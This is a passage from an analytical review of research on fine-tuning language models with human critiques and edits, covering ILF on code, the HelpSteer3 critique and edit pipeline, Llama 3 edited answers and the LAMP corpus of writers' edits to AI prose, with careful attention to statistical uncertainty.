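ILF raised CodeGen's first-try success rate by ten points, from 26% for the untrained model to 36%. The journal paper's abstract describes the improvement as 22% to 36%, but the 22% is the rate after training on the benchmark's solutions.

Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but the size of the test set limits the uncertainty. A rate of 36% on 100 tasks has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64 / 100}$, or 4.8 points. For the difference between 36% and 33%, the limit would be about 6.7 points if the two models' results were independent. Both models were tested on the same tasks and presumably failed many of the same ones, which makes the true error smaller. Even if it is half as large, ILF's three-point lead over human repairs is less than one standard error.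 The 14-point lead over the benchmark's solutions is more than two standard errors even at the upper limit, and the ten-point gain over the untrained model is about one and a half at the limit and three at half of it. These figures leave out random variation in the training run, such as which passing refinement was drawn.

Results with other refinement models support the same conclusion. Models trained on refinements from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each prompted with two examples, scored one point above and one point below the model trained on human repairs. As with summaries, the refinements seem to be about as good to train on as human corrections, and there is no good evidence that they are better.

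The comparison with human repairs was also uneven. A reviewer pointed out that ILF used strictly more human data to get from 33% to 36%, because its refinement model was trained on human repairs and then needed critiques as well. The annotators had repaired programs for all 128 tasks, but the comparison model trained only on the 78 where the refinement model had succeeded. Adding the other 50 repairs, and the 44 used to train the refinement model, might have closed the gap or reversed it. On the other hand, the researchers tuned the training settings for every method except ILF, which reused the settings they had found for training on the benchmark's solutions.

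Chen and colleagues told the reviewer that a strong enough refinement model needs no training on human repairs, and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results support that. The results don't show how much the critiques helped, though. GPT-4 could probably solve many beginners' exercises from the description alone, so its refinements might have been nearly as good without any critique.

### Is familiar text easier to learn from?

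Oddly, the table shows that training on the benchmark's own solutions did not improve CodeGen's first-try rate, even though these solutions are correct and were as numerous as the refinements. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that they are unlike the programs CodeGen writes, and that a model learns more easily from text close to its own distribution. The refinements start from CodeGen's own drafts and change them little.

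They tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(L/T)$$

Here $L$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss on a text of $T$ tokens, so $L/T$ is the average loss per token. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1/100. The untrained CodeGen's perplexities for the benchmark's solutions, the human repairs and the refinements had similar distributions overall, but more of the benchmark's solutions had a perplexity of 100 or higher.

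This is weak support. There may be little to explain, since the fall from 26% to 22% is well within the noise and the ten-try rate rose from 59% to 63%. The researchers also did not remove the high-perplexity solutions and train again, which would have tested the idea directly. The refinements differ from the benchmark's solutions in a second way, since each one repairs a mistake that CodeGen actually makes. Chen and colleagues mention this advantage, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of familiarity.

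They add that training on refinements should require smaller changes to the model's weights. They did not measure this, and in the summary experiments, training on refinements moved the model further than training on human-written summaries did.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) later tested the hypothesis more directly in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, using MBPP among other benchmarks. Training Mistral 7B on GPT-4's answers instead of MBPP's own solutions raised its first-try success rate from 27.6% to 35.4%. The same change made almost no difference for Llama 2 13B (20.0% and 20.2%).

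GPT-4's answers could just be better explained, so Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity. On algebra problems, Mistral reached 30.3% after training on the low-perplexity versions and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity ones. The difference was smaller on commonsense questions, at 72.2% against 70.2%. This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of familiarity, although the high-perplexity paraphrases may also be more clumsily written.

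In their last experiment, which resembles the human repairs in Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 corrected Mistral's own drafts, changing as little as possible. The corrected drafts had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for answers that GPT-4 wrote itself. Training on either kind of data gave 35.4% on MBPP, and on the four other benchmarks the corrected drafts did better on two and worse on two. GPT-4 often left errors in the corrected drafts, which put them at a disadvantage. Still, when the training text was already fairly familiar, making it more familiar brought no consistent benefit.

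Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, give the hypothesis a precise form. Let $p(y)$ be the probability the untrained model gives to answer $y$, and let $C$ be the set of acceptable answers. Among all distributions that produce only acceptable answers, the closest to the model in KL divergence is

$$p_C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} \ \text{ for } y \in C, \qquad Z = \sum_{y \in C} p(y)$$

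and zero for every other answer. In other words, the ideal training data are the answers the model would give if it gave only right ones. For any other distribution $\pi$ over acceptable answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_C) - \log Z$$

The first term on the right is zero when $\pi$ equals $p_C$, and the second is a distance that remains however the answer is worded. That distance is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ if the model solves a task half the time, and about 4.6 if it solves the task once in a hundred attempts. So on hard tasks, even the most familiar correct answer is far from what the model usually writes.

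When $Z$ is large, a developer can sample from $p_C$ by letting the model answer many times and keeping the correct answers. When the model fails a task 30 times out of 30, this is slow or hopeless, and the model needs outside information. ILF gets this information from a critique. Karan and colleagues instead show the model an expert's solution and ask it to continue in its own words. Their procedure then repeatedly cuts the text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text the model would have been likely to write without seeing the solution.

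They found the same pattern as Chen and colleagues, but the effect was much larger. The small model Qwen2.5-3B solved 31.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions lowered this to 24.3%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten ones raised it to 49.5%. Familiarity may not explain all of the gain, because the model was also prompted to include its thinking, which the original solutions may have left out.

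The chemistry experiment is cleaner because Karan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied only the number of rewriting steps. As the steps increased from zero to ten, the training text moved steadily closer to the model's own distribution and accuracy tended to rise, from 61.3% to 66.0% on 600 problems. When they trained Qwen on text that the procedure had fitted to a different model, Olmo, it did worse than with any other method. This result fits poorly with Ren and colleagues' suggestion that text from any language model is familiar to the others.

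A model can still learn a great deal from unfamiliar text. In the same chemistry experiment, fine-tuning on GPT-5's unaltered solutions raised the model's score from 34.3% to 61.8%, which is most of the total gain. On medical questions, rewriting improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only one point.

Other papers disagree about how familiar training examples should be to the model. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) selects, for each instruction, the answer that is most probable under the model being trained, and reports that low-probability answers harm performance. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that the most predictable examples failed to improve reasoning, apparently because they contained too little new information. Very unpredictable examples also did badly, and moderately predictable ones did best. A middle range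 makes sense for corrections, because a model's own faulty draft is highly familiar to it, yet training on that draft would teach it nothing useful.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it scores one wording and ignores equivalent ones. If a model could express a familiar idea in ten equally likely ways, it would give each a low probability. Some of the benchmark solutions that had high perplexity under CodeGen may have been ordinary programs with unusual variable names.

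### Human critics and a model of 2022

Chen and colleagues also used InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, instead of people to write both the critiques and the refinements. They inspected 50 critiques from each source and compared the resulting models.

| | Human critiques | InstructGPT critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 69 words | 24 words |
| Average number of bugs addressed | 1.8 | 1.1 |
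| Unrelated to the program's faults | 0% | 8% |
| Found nothing to fix | 0% | 14% |
| CodeGen's first-try rate after training | 36% | 19–25% |

In one task, the program had to count the letters whose place in a word matches their place in the alphabet, as "b" and "c" do in "xbcefg". The draft counted capital letters instead. InstructGPT's entire critique was "Great job!" The human critic explained that the code never compares the two positions, and proposed adding a second counter to step through the alphabet alongside the word.

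Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They had already checked the human critiques by hand and discarded incorrect ones, so the sample of 50 was unlikely to include many irrelevant ones. They describe no such check for InstructGPT's critiques. A fair test would have compared unfiltered critiques from both, or at least reported how many human critiques failed the check.

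The pass rates are even harder to attribute to the critiques because InstructGPT also wrote the refinements, which were often correct even when its critiques were wrong. In another experiment with 50, 100 and 200 tasks, Chen and colleagues trained CodeGen only on InstructGPT refinements that passed the tests. More data helped a little, but the results stayed below ILF's. Since these programs all worked, bad critiques could have hurt the results only indirectly, for instance by leaving harder tasks unsolved and therefore absent from the training set.

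Training on InstructGPT's refinements left CodeGen below its untrained score of 26%. When asked why, the researchers replied that InstructGPT often wrote its own solution instead of revising the draft, so CodeGen had to learn a different way of solving the problem. This is the familiarity hypothesis again. Perplexities for InstructGPT's programs would test it, but the researchers published none. The shortfall may also be due to chance, at least for the better of the two versions, which scored 25%. The researchers did not give human and InstructGPT critiques of the same drafts to the same refinement model, which would have isolated the critic's effect.

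The gap in the table is therefore between a whole pipeline built on a 2022 model and one built on paid annotators whose work the researchers had checked. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved, and it can't be used to predict how well a current model would write critiques.

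## A large dataset with separate critics and editors

The ILF experiments used models from 2022 and tasks with short answers. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) collected critiques and edits of answers to the ordinary questions people ask chatbots, on a much larger scale. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through two outside companies.

ILF uses corrections to train a model that answers alone, whereas NVIDIA used them to train one model to criticise drafts and another to edit them, so that the pair could improve an answer before the user sees it. In a final experiment, the researchers also trained a model to give the improved answers unaided. The scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models would gain.

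### Who criticised and who edited

The prompts came from real chatbot conversations and cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. For each prompt, the researchers took answers from two of 17 models. Three to five critics then read both answers and wrote a critique of two to ten sentences for each. They could look up facts online but not use a language model.

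Every critique opens with a rating of the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings agreed most, because they had found that a critic who disagreed with all the others, such as one who wrote "slightly helpful" when four wrote "perfectly helpful", tended to be mistaken. When the closest three ratings were still far apart, they dropped the answer from the critique model's training data. A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), applies the same rule to choices between two answers.

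This filter compares the critics' ratings and ignores the content of their complaints. Wang and colleagues wanted the complaints to vary somewhat, since three people notice more faults than one, and they varied a lot. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, later used a language model to break the critiques into short judgements, such as whether an answer was clear. They kept a judgement only if each of the other critics had raised something similar, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million. The test was deliberately strict, so the real overlap was probably higher. Still, a mistaken complaint could easily pass the original filter if its rating was similar to the other critics' ratings.

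A separate pool of annotators edited the answers, with instructions to follow the critiques. The researchers left out answers that most critics had rated perfectly helpful, because an editor could not meaningfully improve them. They also left out answers rated not helpful, because these would have needed complete rewriting, which would have taught the edit model to ignore the draft. The edit model therefore learned only from drafts of middling quality, much as the experiment on programs kept mostly programs that needed small repairs.

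The sizes of the resulting datasets are easy to misread, because they count different things.

| Dataset | What one entry is | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Critique set | An answer with up to three critiques | 81,642 |
| Edit set | A draft that an editor revised | 14,461 |
| Edit preference set | A draft with both a good and a bad edit | 3,274 |

The critique set therefore holds up to about 245,000 critiques. This is consistent with the training run, which used 1,858 batches of 128 examples, or about 238,000 examples. The edit set is less than a fifth as large. Each edited answer comes with 2.3 critiques on average, and the researchers presented these in every possible order so that the model would not rely on their order. That turned fewer than 14,000 different edits into about 49,000 training examples.

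### Editors who followed their own opinion

Early in the project, many editors made the changes they thought were needed instead of the ones the critics had asked for. The researchers call these "bad edits" and had some of the tasks redone, which gave them a bad and a good edit of the same draft.

One prompt was "Tourism marriage". The draft explained destination weddings in eight numbered points and listed popular places. One of the three critics only praised the answer, another rated it perfect, and the third said that the point about "unique experiences" was generic and unnecessary. The good edit deleted only that point. The bad edit also removed a point about the local economy, added a sentence on vendors' prices, and ended with a new paragraph explaining that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

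The bad edit is "bad" in that the editor did not follow the critiques, and a couple planning a wedding might well prefer it. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns to follow critiques, which teaches it to write better answers only if the critics were right.

Wang and colleagues looked at samples where the two groups disagreed and found the critics right much more often, though they give no figures. They attribute the difference to incentives, because an editor who finds a serious fault has to fix it, while a critic only has to point it out. The lengths of the edits fit this explanation. Bad edits shortened the draft by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33, and deleting is easier than writing. But the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 800 characters, and the bad edit of the wedding answer made it longer.

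The critics in the experiment on programs had the same incentive to overlook faults that were hard to repair, because they also made the repairs. Separating the two jobs removes that incentive, but the editor may then disagree with the critic.

The researchers therefore had to check which critiques each editor had used. Editors wrote a short summary of their changes, and a language model judged whether the summary addressed each critique. The researchers left out of the training example any critique that the summary did not address, so that the edit model would not learn to disregard instructions. Because the check relied on the editor's summary, it would not catch an editor who claimed to have fixed something without doing so.

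### Why the edit model copied its drafts

The researchers trained four models, all starting from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta:

1. The critique model learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to write the human critique when given a prompt and an answer.
2. The first edit model learned by SFT to write the edited answer when given the prompt, the draft and up to three critiques.
3. The edit reward model, which began as a copy of that edit model, learned from preference pairs to score edits.
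4. The final edit model came from further training of the first one by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the scores.

The last two were needed because the SFT edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the critiques identified clear faults. No human editor in the data had done this. Wang and colleagues suspect the loss function is the cause, because it weights every token equally although editors leave most tokens unchanged.

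Suppose a draft has 400 tokens and the editor changes 20 of them. If the model at first gives each of the 380 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.8, they add about 85 to the loss. Once the model has learned to copy the draft, a simple rule that works on every example, it gives them a probability of 0.99 and they add less than 4. The 20 changed tokens still have a high loss, and predicting them requires understanding the critique and guessing the editor's wording.

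Greedy generation, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, can make this worse. NVIDIA's edit model generated text this way. An edit can begin almost anywhere, so it is unlikely to begin at any particular position. If a model gives the draft's next token a probability of 0.99 at each of 400 positions, the complete copy has a probability of only $0.99^{400}$, or about 1.8%, but greedy generation would produce it every time.

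ILF's final model cannot take this shortcut because its prompt contains no draft, but other models that revise text do take it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on examples of successful self-correction often made no edits, and used reinforcement learning for the same reason NVIDIA did.

Inconsistent editing may be a second cause of the copying, since copying is a sensible guess when an editor's changes can't be predicted. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala. On literary texts, a model copied the translation in 71.5% of 200 sampled sentences, all of which needed an edit. About half of the human edits to these texts were purely stylistic. On news and encyclopedia articles, where the edits were more consistent, the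 model's changes improved the translations. HelpSteer3's editors had critiques to follow, which should have made their changes more predictable, but the copying appeared there too.

To discourage copying, NVIDIA made two preference pairs from each draft in the edit preference set, one ranking the good edit above the bad edit and one ranking the good edit above the unchanged draft. The reward model scores a whole answer at once, so a copy receives no credit for the hundreds of tokens it gets right. The pairs with bad edits also matter, because a reward model trained only on the pairs with unchanged drafts could have learned to reward any change.

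In the reinforcement learning stage, the edit model wrote four edits for each draft, and the training compared each score with the average of the other three:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If a copy scores −2 and the other edits score 1, 1 and 2, the copy gets $A = -2 - 4/3 \approx -3.3$ and the best edit gets $A = 2 - 0 = 2$. Training makes edits with a positive $A$ more probable and edits with a negative $A$ less probable. After this stage, the model no longer produced plain copies. Some methods from 2026 instead address the cause of the copying by computing the loss only on the words that changed.

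Reinforcement learning also made the answers longer, from 2,284 characters on average to 2,614. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer copying drafts unchanged, but that can explain only a small part of the increase. The SFT edit model copied about 30% of drafts and added 85 characters per draft on average, or about 120 per draft it changed. Adding 120 characters to the copied drafts as well would have raised the average by about 36 characters, not 330. The reward model may account for much of the rest. The good edits in its training pairs were 155 characters longer on average than the bad ones, so it could have learned to favour length.

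### Did the critiques help?

To find out what each part of the system contributed, the researchers used different versions of it to improve answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, then NVIDIA's strongest model of that size. They used two main benchmarks. Arena Hard has 500 difficult questions, more than half of them about programming, and its score is how often a GPT-4 judge picks the model's answers over those of an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval has 805 simpler questions and corrects its score for the judge's bias toward long answers.

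| System | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval (standard error) | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 (1.7) | 2,200 |
| Same model prompted to criticise and edit itself | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 (1.2) | 3,587 |
| Edit model trained without critiques | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 (1.3) | 2,534 |
| Critique model and SFT edit model | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 (1.4) | 2,284 |
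| Critique model and final edit model | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 (1.3) | 2,614 |

On Arena Hard, edits made with critiques scored 1.9 points higher than edits made without them, and the full system scored 2.0 points higher than the draft. The intervals overlap in both cases, which does not rule out a real difference, but each gap is only about 1.8 standard errors if the errors are independent. The true error may be smaller because all the systems answered the same questions. The 0.6-point gain from reinforcement learning is well within the noise, so the evidence for that stage is that it stopped the copying, not that it raised the benchmark score.

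On AlpacaEval the order reverses, and edits without critiques score 67.4 against 64.4 for edits with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple questions need no critique while hard ones need specific advice. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that GPT-3 could improve many summaries when asked only to rewrite them. But the AlpacaEval gap is less than two standard errors, and the benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. For example, Arena Hard's score isn't corrected for length, although this can't explain why edits with critiques rank higher there, because the edits without critiques were longer.

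The model that edited without critiques was still trained on edits that people had made in response to critiques. The comparison therefore measures the value of showing a critique to the edit model, not the value of having people write critiques.

The system raised the Arena Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B much more, from 62.4 to 74.8. The critique and edit models both started as copies of Llama 3.3, so a stronger base model cannot explain the gain. However, Llama's AlpacaEval score rose only from 35.0 to 36.9, and the researchers did not test edits without critiques on its drafts. Size also mattered. Critique and edit models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, lowered the Arena Hard scores of both an 8-billion-parameter model and Nemotron.

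### What sampling and selection added

NVIDIA's main result was a score of 92.7 on Arena Hard, slightly above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. The researchers raised the score from 85.0 to 88.5 just by having Nemotron write 16 answers to each question and using a general reward model to pick one, so much of the total gain did not come from critiques or edits.

They then used about the same amount of computation to produce eight drafts per question and edit each with 16 critiques. Using the same reward model to choose among the results gave a score of 91.0. Many of the critique model's comments contained only praise, so the researchers generated extra comments and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "but" they contained. Replacing the reward model with a newer selection model raised the score to 92.7.

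Sampling and selection account for 3.5 points of the 7.7-point rise, critiques and edits for 2.5, and the new selection model for 1.7. The 2.5-point gap is the paper's best evidence that the human critiques and edits helped, because both systems used similar computation and the same selection model. The gap is almost three standard errors. Comparing the 92.7 with the 88.5 would be unfair, because nobody tried the new selection model on the 16 unedited answers.

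People judged the system only once, on 50 general questions. Three annotators compared each answer from the scaled-up system with Nemotron's own, and the researchers excluded six questions where at least one annotator found both answers invalid. Of the remaining 44, the system's answer was better on 16, about the same on 21 and worse on 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Most of the differences were slight, and the test does not show how much of any improvement came from editing rather than from sampling and selection. The annotators' main reasons for their preferences were better accuracy, coherence and conciseness, which is some evidence that they were not just favoring longer answers.

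### Training a model to answer in one pass

The scaled-up system generates about 16 times as much text as a single answer. To avoid generating that much text for every new prompt, the researchers ran the system once on about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned models to produce its final answers from the prompts alone. This is called distillation, and it resembles the last step of ILF, except that models wrote all the critiques and edits.

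| Model | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

Nemotron wrote the drafts and scored 85.0 before any editing, so Llama 3.3 might have made much of its rise from 62.4 to 88.8 by imitating Nemotron's unedited answers. Nemotron's own improvement of 3.4 points is a better measure of the effect of human feedback, since it learned from improved versions of its own answers. But that improvement also includes the effect of sampling and selection, which had raised Nemotron's score by 3.5 points without any edits.

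Two further training runs would have separated these effects, one on Nemotron's unedited answers and one on the best of 16 unedited answers. Without them, we can't tell how much of the distilled models' improvement came from the human data. The distilled models' answers were also longer. Llama 3.3's average answer grew from 1,828 to 2,838 characters, although its AlpacaEval score, which corrects for length, also rose from 35.0 to 61.6.

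### Critiques as lessons in judging

Other researchers have since used HelpSteer3's critiques to train models that judge answers. These models usually learn from whether they picked the answer that people preferred, but they can pick the right answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, found that 20–30% of leading models' correct choices came with flawed critiques. The team trained judging models with an extra reward for making the same main points as the human critic, which improved the models' choices on HelpSteer3's validation set. HelpSteer3's critics often raised different points from one another, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have made valid points that no human critic raised.

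In October 2026, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 12,000 of the dataset's examples with 48,000 from other sources that had only a preference label. Its method, which needs no editors, trained a helper model on the human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, then used that model to make such lists for the other examples. The resulting judging models did better on seven benchmarks than models trained on preference labels alone.

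### Edited answers in Llama 3

Meta had collected edits for its Llama 3 models a year earlier, without dividing the work between critics and editors. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two answers to a prompt and said how strongly they preferred one. Meta then encouraged them to improve the preferred answer by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

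Meta used these rankings to train its reward model. It also trained Llama 3 by direct preference optimization (DPO), but does not say in its description of that stage whether it included the edited answers. Meta added the SFT loss on the better answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep DPO from making that answer less likely.

Ranking every edited answer above the others assumes that people improve what they edit. HelpSteer3's bad edits are a reason to check this assumption, although those edits departed from the critiques and did not necessarily make the drafts worse. Meta's annotators had no critiques to follow and chose what to improve, so they could not make a bad edit in NVIDIA's sense, but they had the same incentive to leave difficult faults uncorrected. Meta reviewed the quality of its annotations but published no comparison of reward models trained with and without the edited answers,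 so the contribution of those answers to Llama 3 is unknown.

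## Professional writers editing AI prose

The editors in NVIDIA's dataset followed other people's critiques. In literary prose, noticing the fault is often the hard part. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), professional writers found the weak phrases themselves, named the kind of weakness and rewrote them. Eighteen writers, all trained in creative-writing programmes, made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of literary fiction and creative non-fiction. The resulting corpus is called LAMP, short for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

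### Working back from published paragraphs

To get realistic tasks, the researchers started from about 1,200 published paragraphs. Most came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and the rest from an advice column and from travel, food and personal writing in *The New York Times*. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a question to which the paragraph could be an answer. From an essay about improving a father's dating profile, for instance, it produced a question about how the new photos and prompts affected his success. The researchers discarded badly formed or overly specific questions, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about a third of the rest. The researchers instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and the answers averaged 205 words.

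A question like this keeps the subject of the original but little of its content, so the model has to invent details that the author already had. Some of the weaknesses the writers found may therefore come from prompts that gave too little detail.

The categories of fault came from a pilot study in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, each based on labels from at least four of the writers. In the main study, writers could also choose "Other", but they did so for only ten edits.

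| Fault | In the draft | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | "the sky seemed to hover" | "the sky hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | "Z.'s laughter grew louder, his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "He laughed more loudly. His words started to slur" |
| Unnecessary exposition | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
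| Cliché | A realization "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "This time, though, she was alone." |
| Purple prose | "The sobs emerged from this deep well of unspoken expectations" | "She cried." |
| Lack of specificity | "Her irritation slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm" | Adds that "the noise just meant that she wasn't the only one awake" |
| Tense inconsistency | Snowflakes "began to drift" down | They "drifted down" |

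The first four categories made up 83% of the edits, and awkward word choice was the most common at 28%. The boundaries between categories are loose. For example, the last edit in the table changes "began to drift" to "drifted". Both are in the past tense, so the edit fixes wordiness rather than inconsistent tense.

### Why edit a draft instead of choosing between two?

Chakrabarty and colleagues object to the usual preference data, in which a person chooses between two drafts. The drafts may differ in plot, tone and wording, so the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. If both drafts have the same fault, the choice provides no information about it, and annotators usually can't reject both. When a writer edits a draft instead, the two versions differ only where the writer objected.

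The three models in the corpus had similar faults. The writers, who did not know which model had produced a paragraph, rated the models about equally and corrected each type of fault in similar proportions across all three. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' paragraphs, and phrases such as "a sense of" and "the weight of" were far more common than in the published originals. Someone choosing between a GPT-4o draft and a Claude draft would often have found the same stock phrases in both.

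An edited pair only partly isolates the faults, though, because it combines all the edits made to a paragraph, about eight on average. A trivial repair and an important one therefore get the same label. LAMP records each edit separately, so a developer could build pairs that differ in a single edit.

An unchanged sentence is also ambiguous, because the writer may have liked it or may have thought it couldn't be fixed. The writers mostly reworded existing text. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. By an automatic measure of similarity, about 70% of the replacements and insertions kept the original meaning, although the researchers admit that their threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Edits of this kind can make a dull paragraph cleaner without making its content more interesting.

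### Where the writers disagreed

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. On average, a writer marked 57% of the text that another writer had marked. This fell to 23% when counting only text that both writers had assigned to the same category.

The researchers did not report a chance baseline for the 0.57. Eight edits of ten words each would cover about 39% of a 205-word paragraph, and two people marking that much at random would overlap by about 0.39. The writers probably agreed more than chance would predict, but by less than the raw figure suggests.

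Three writers edited a draft that described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called the phrase a cliché. One of them changed it to "The numbers stared back", and the other had the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". The third writer labelled it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Preference pairs made from these edits would all mark the riddle phrase as rejected, but each would have a different preferred version. SFT would train the model only on the edited versions, one of which is arguably as overwritten as the original.

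The amount of editing is an even less reliable signal. Writers changed more in paragraphs they had rated lower, but the correlation was only −0.31, so the rating accounts for about a tenth of the variation in edit distance. If a training method used edit distance as a penalty, the penalty would therefore depend a good deal on who did the editing, at least for prose like this.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three copy-editors to mark faults in news articles and short answers to questions. In the articles, their overlap on the faulty passages ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was "slop", with kappa scores between −0.12 and 0.11, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for chance and the overlap measure does not, so the two figures can't be compared directly, though they seem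 to favour edits over overall choices.

Professional writers also have different tastes from the general public. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) background agreed with each other about writing quality more (kappa of 0.41) than college-educated general readers did (0.08). The MFA readers strongly preferred human excerpts to those of prompted models, while the general readers preferred the models' excerpts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly found that a mostly expert group gave more weight to thematic development and expressive style. Training on LAMP therefore teaches a model what MFA-trained writers like, which is reasonable for literary fiction but may not suit everything people ask a chatbot to write.

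### Did other writers prefer the edited paragraphs?

Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the draft, a writer's edit and a model's edit. Three of them ranked each of 200 sets, giving 600 rankings, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. The model that wrote the draft also edited it, using 25 examples of writers' rewrites for each category of fault. In half the sets it found the faults itself, and in the other half it rewrote phrases a writer had marked.

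| Version | Average rank when the model found the faults | Average rank when a writer marked them |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Edited by a model | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Unedited draft | 2.55 | 2.47 |

An average rank of 1.5 out of three means a version won about 75% of its one-to-one comparisons. The writers' versions came first 65% of the time, and the unedited drafts came last 60% of the time.

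The judges agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's W of 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the researchers calculated W separately for each set, random rankings by three judges would average about 0.33. The judges had also just spent weeks or months marking these seven faults, so they were likely to notice them and prefer text without them. A stricter test would have used professional writers who had never seen the list.

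The model's edits ranked equally well whether writers or models had marked the faults, even though the models' markings overlapped with the writers' by at most 0.46. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their rewriting rather than their detection of faults. The result also weakens the idea that a writer's choice of which phrases to mark is especially informative. Perhaps the drafts contained so many weak phrases that almost any selection would have worked as well.

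The models were good at simplifying purple prose, and once reduced a long comparison with haze over a park to "he remained confused". They were worst at adding specific detail. In the table's example, the writer explained that the woman was calm because she wasn't the only one awake. The model instead wrote that the repetitive noise "became almost hypnotic", which describes the noise more elaborately but doesn't give the character a thought.

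### A reward model trained on the edits

A follow-up study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), used the corpus to train a Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM). It reports that LAMP has 1,282 pairs instead of 1,057, and used 1,000 of them for training.

Each pair provided two kinds of lesson. The model learned to pick the edited version when shown both, in either order, and to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that the editor had given the paragraph before and after editing. The best version used ModernBERT-Large, a language model that reads text but does not write it. It represents a paragraph $y$ as a list of numbers $v(y)$ and computes the score roughly as

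$$s(y) = 1 + 9\,\sigma\big(w \cdot v(y)\big)$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training reduces the squared difference between $s(y)$ and the editor's score. Unlike a preference label, these scores also measure how good each text is. However, the editors gave both scores after finishing their own edits, so they had an obvious reason to see an improvement.

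To test WQRM, the researchers combined five datasets of paired texts. The table shows how often WQRM, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, each picked the better text.

| Test set | Texts compared | WQRM | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and models | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and models' stories | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
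| LAMP test set | Drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Acclaimed authors and MFA students imitating them | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two models, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

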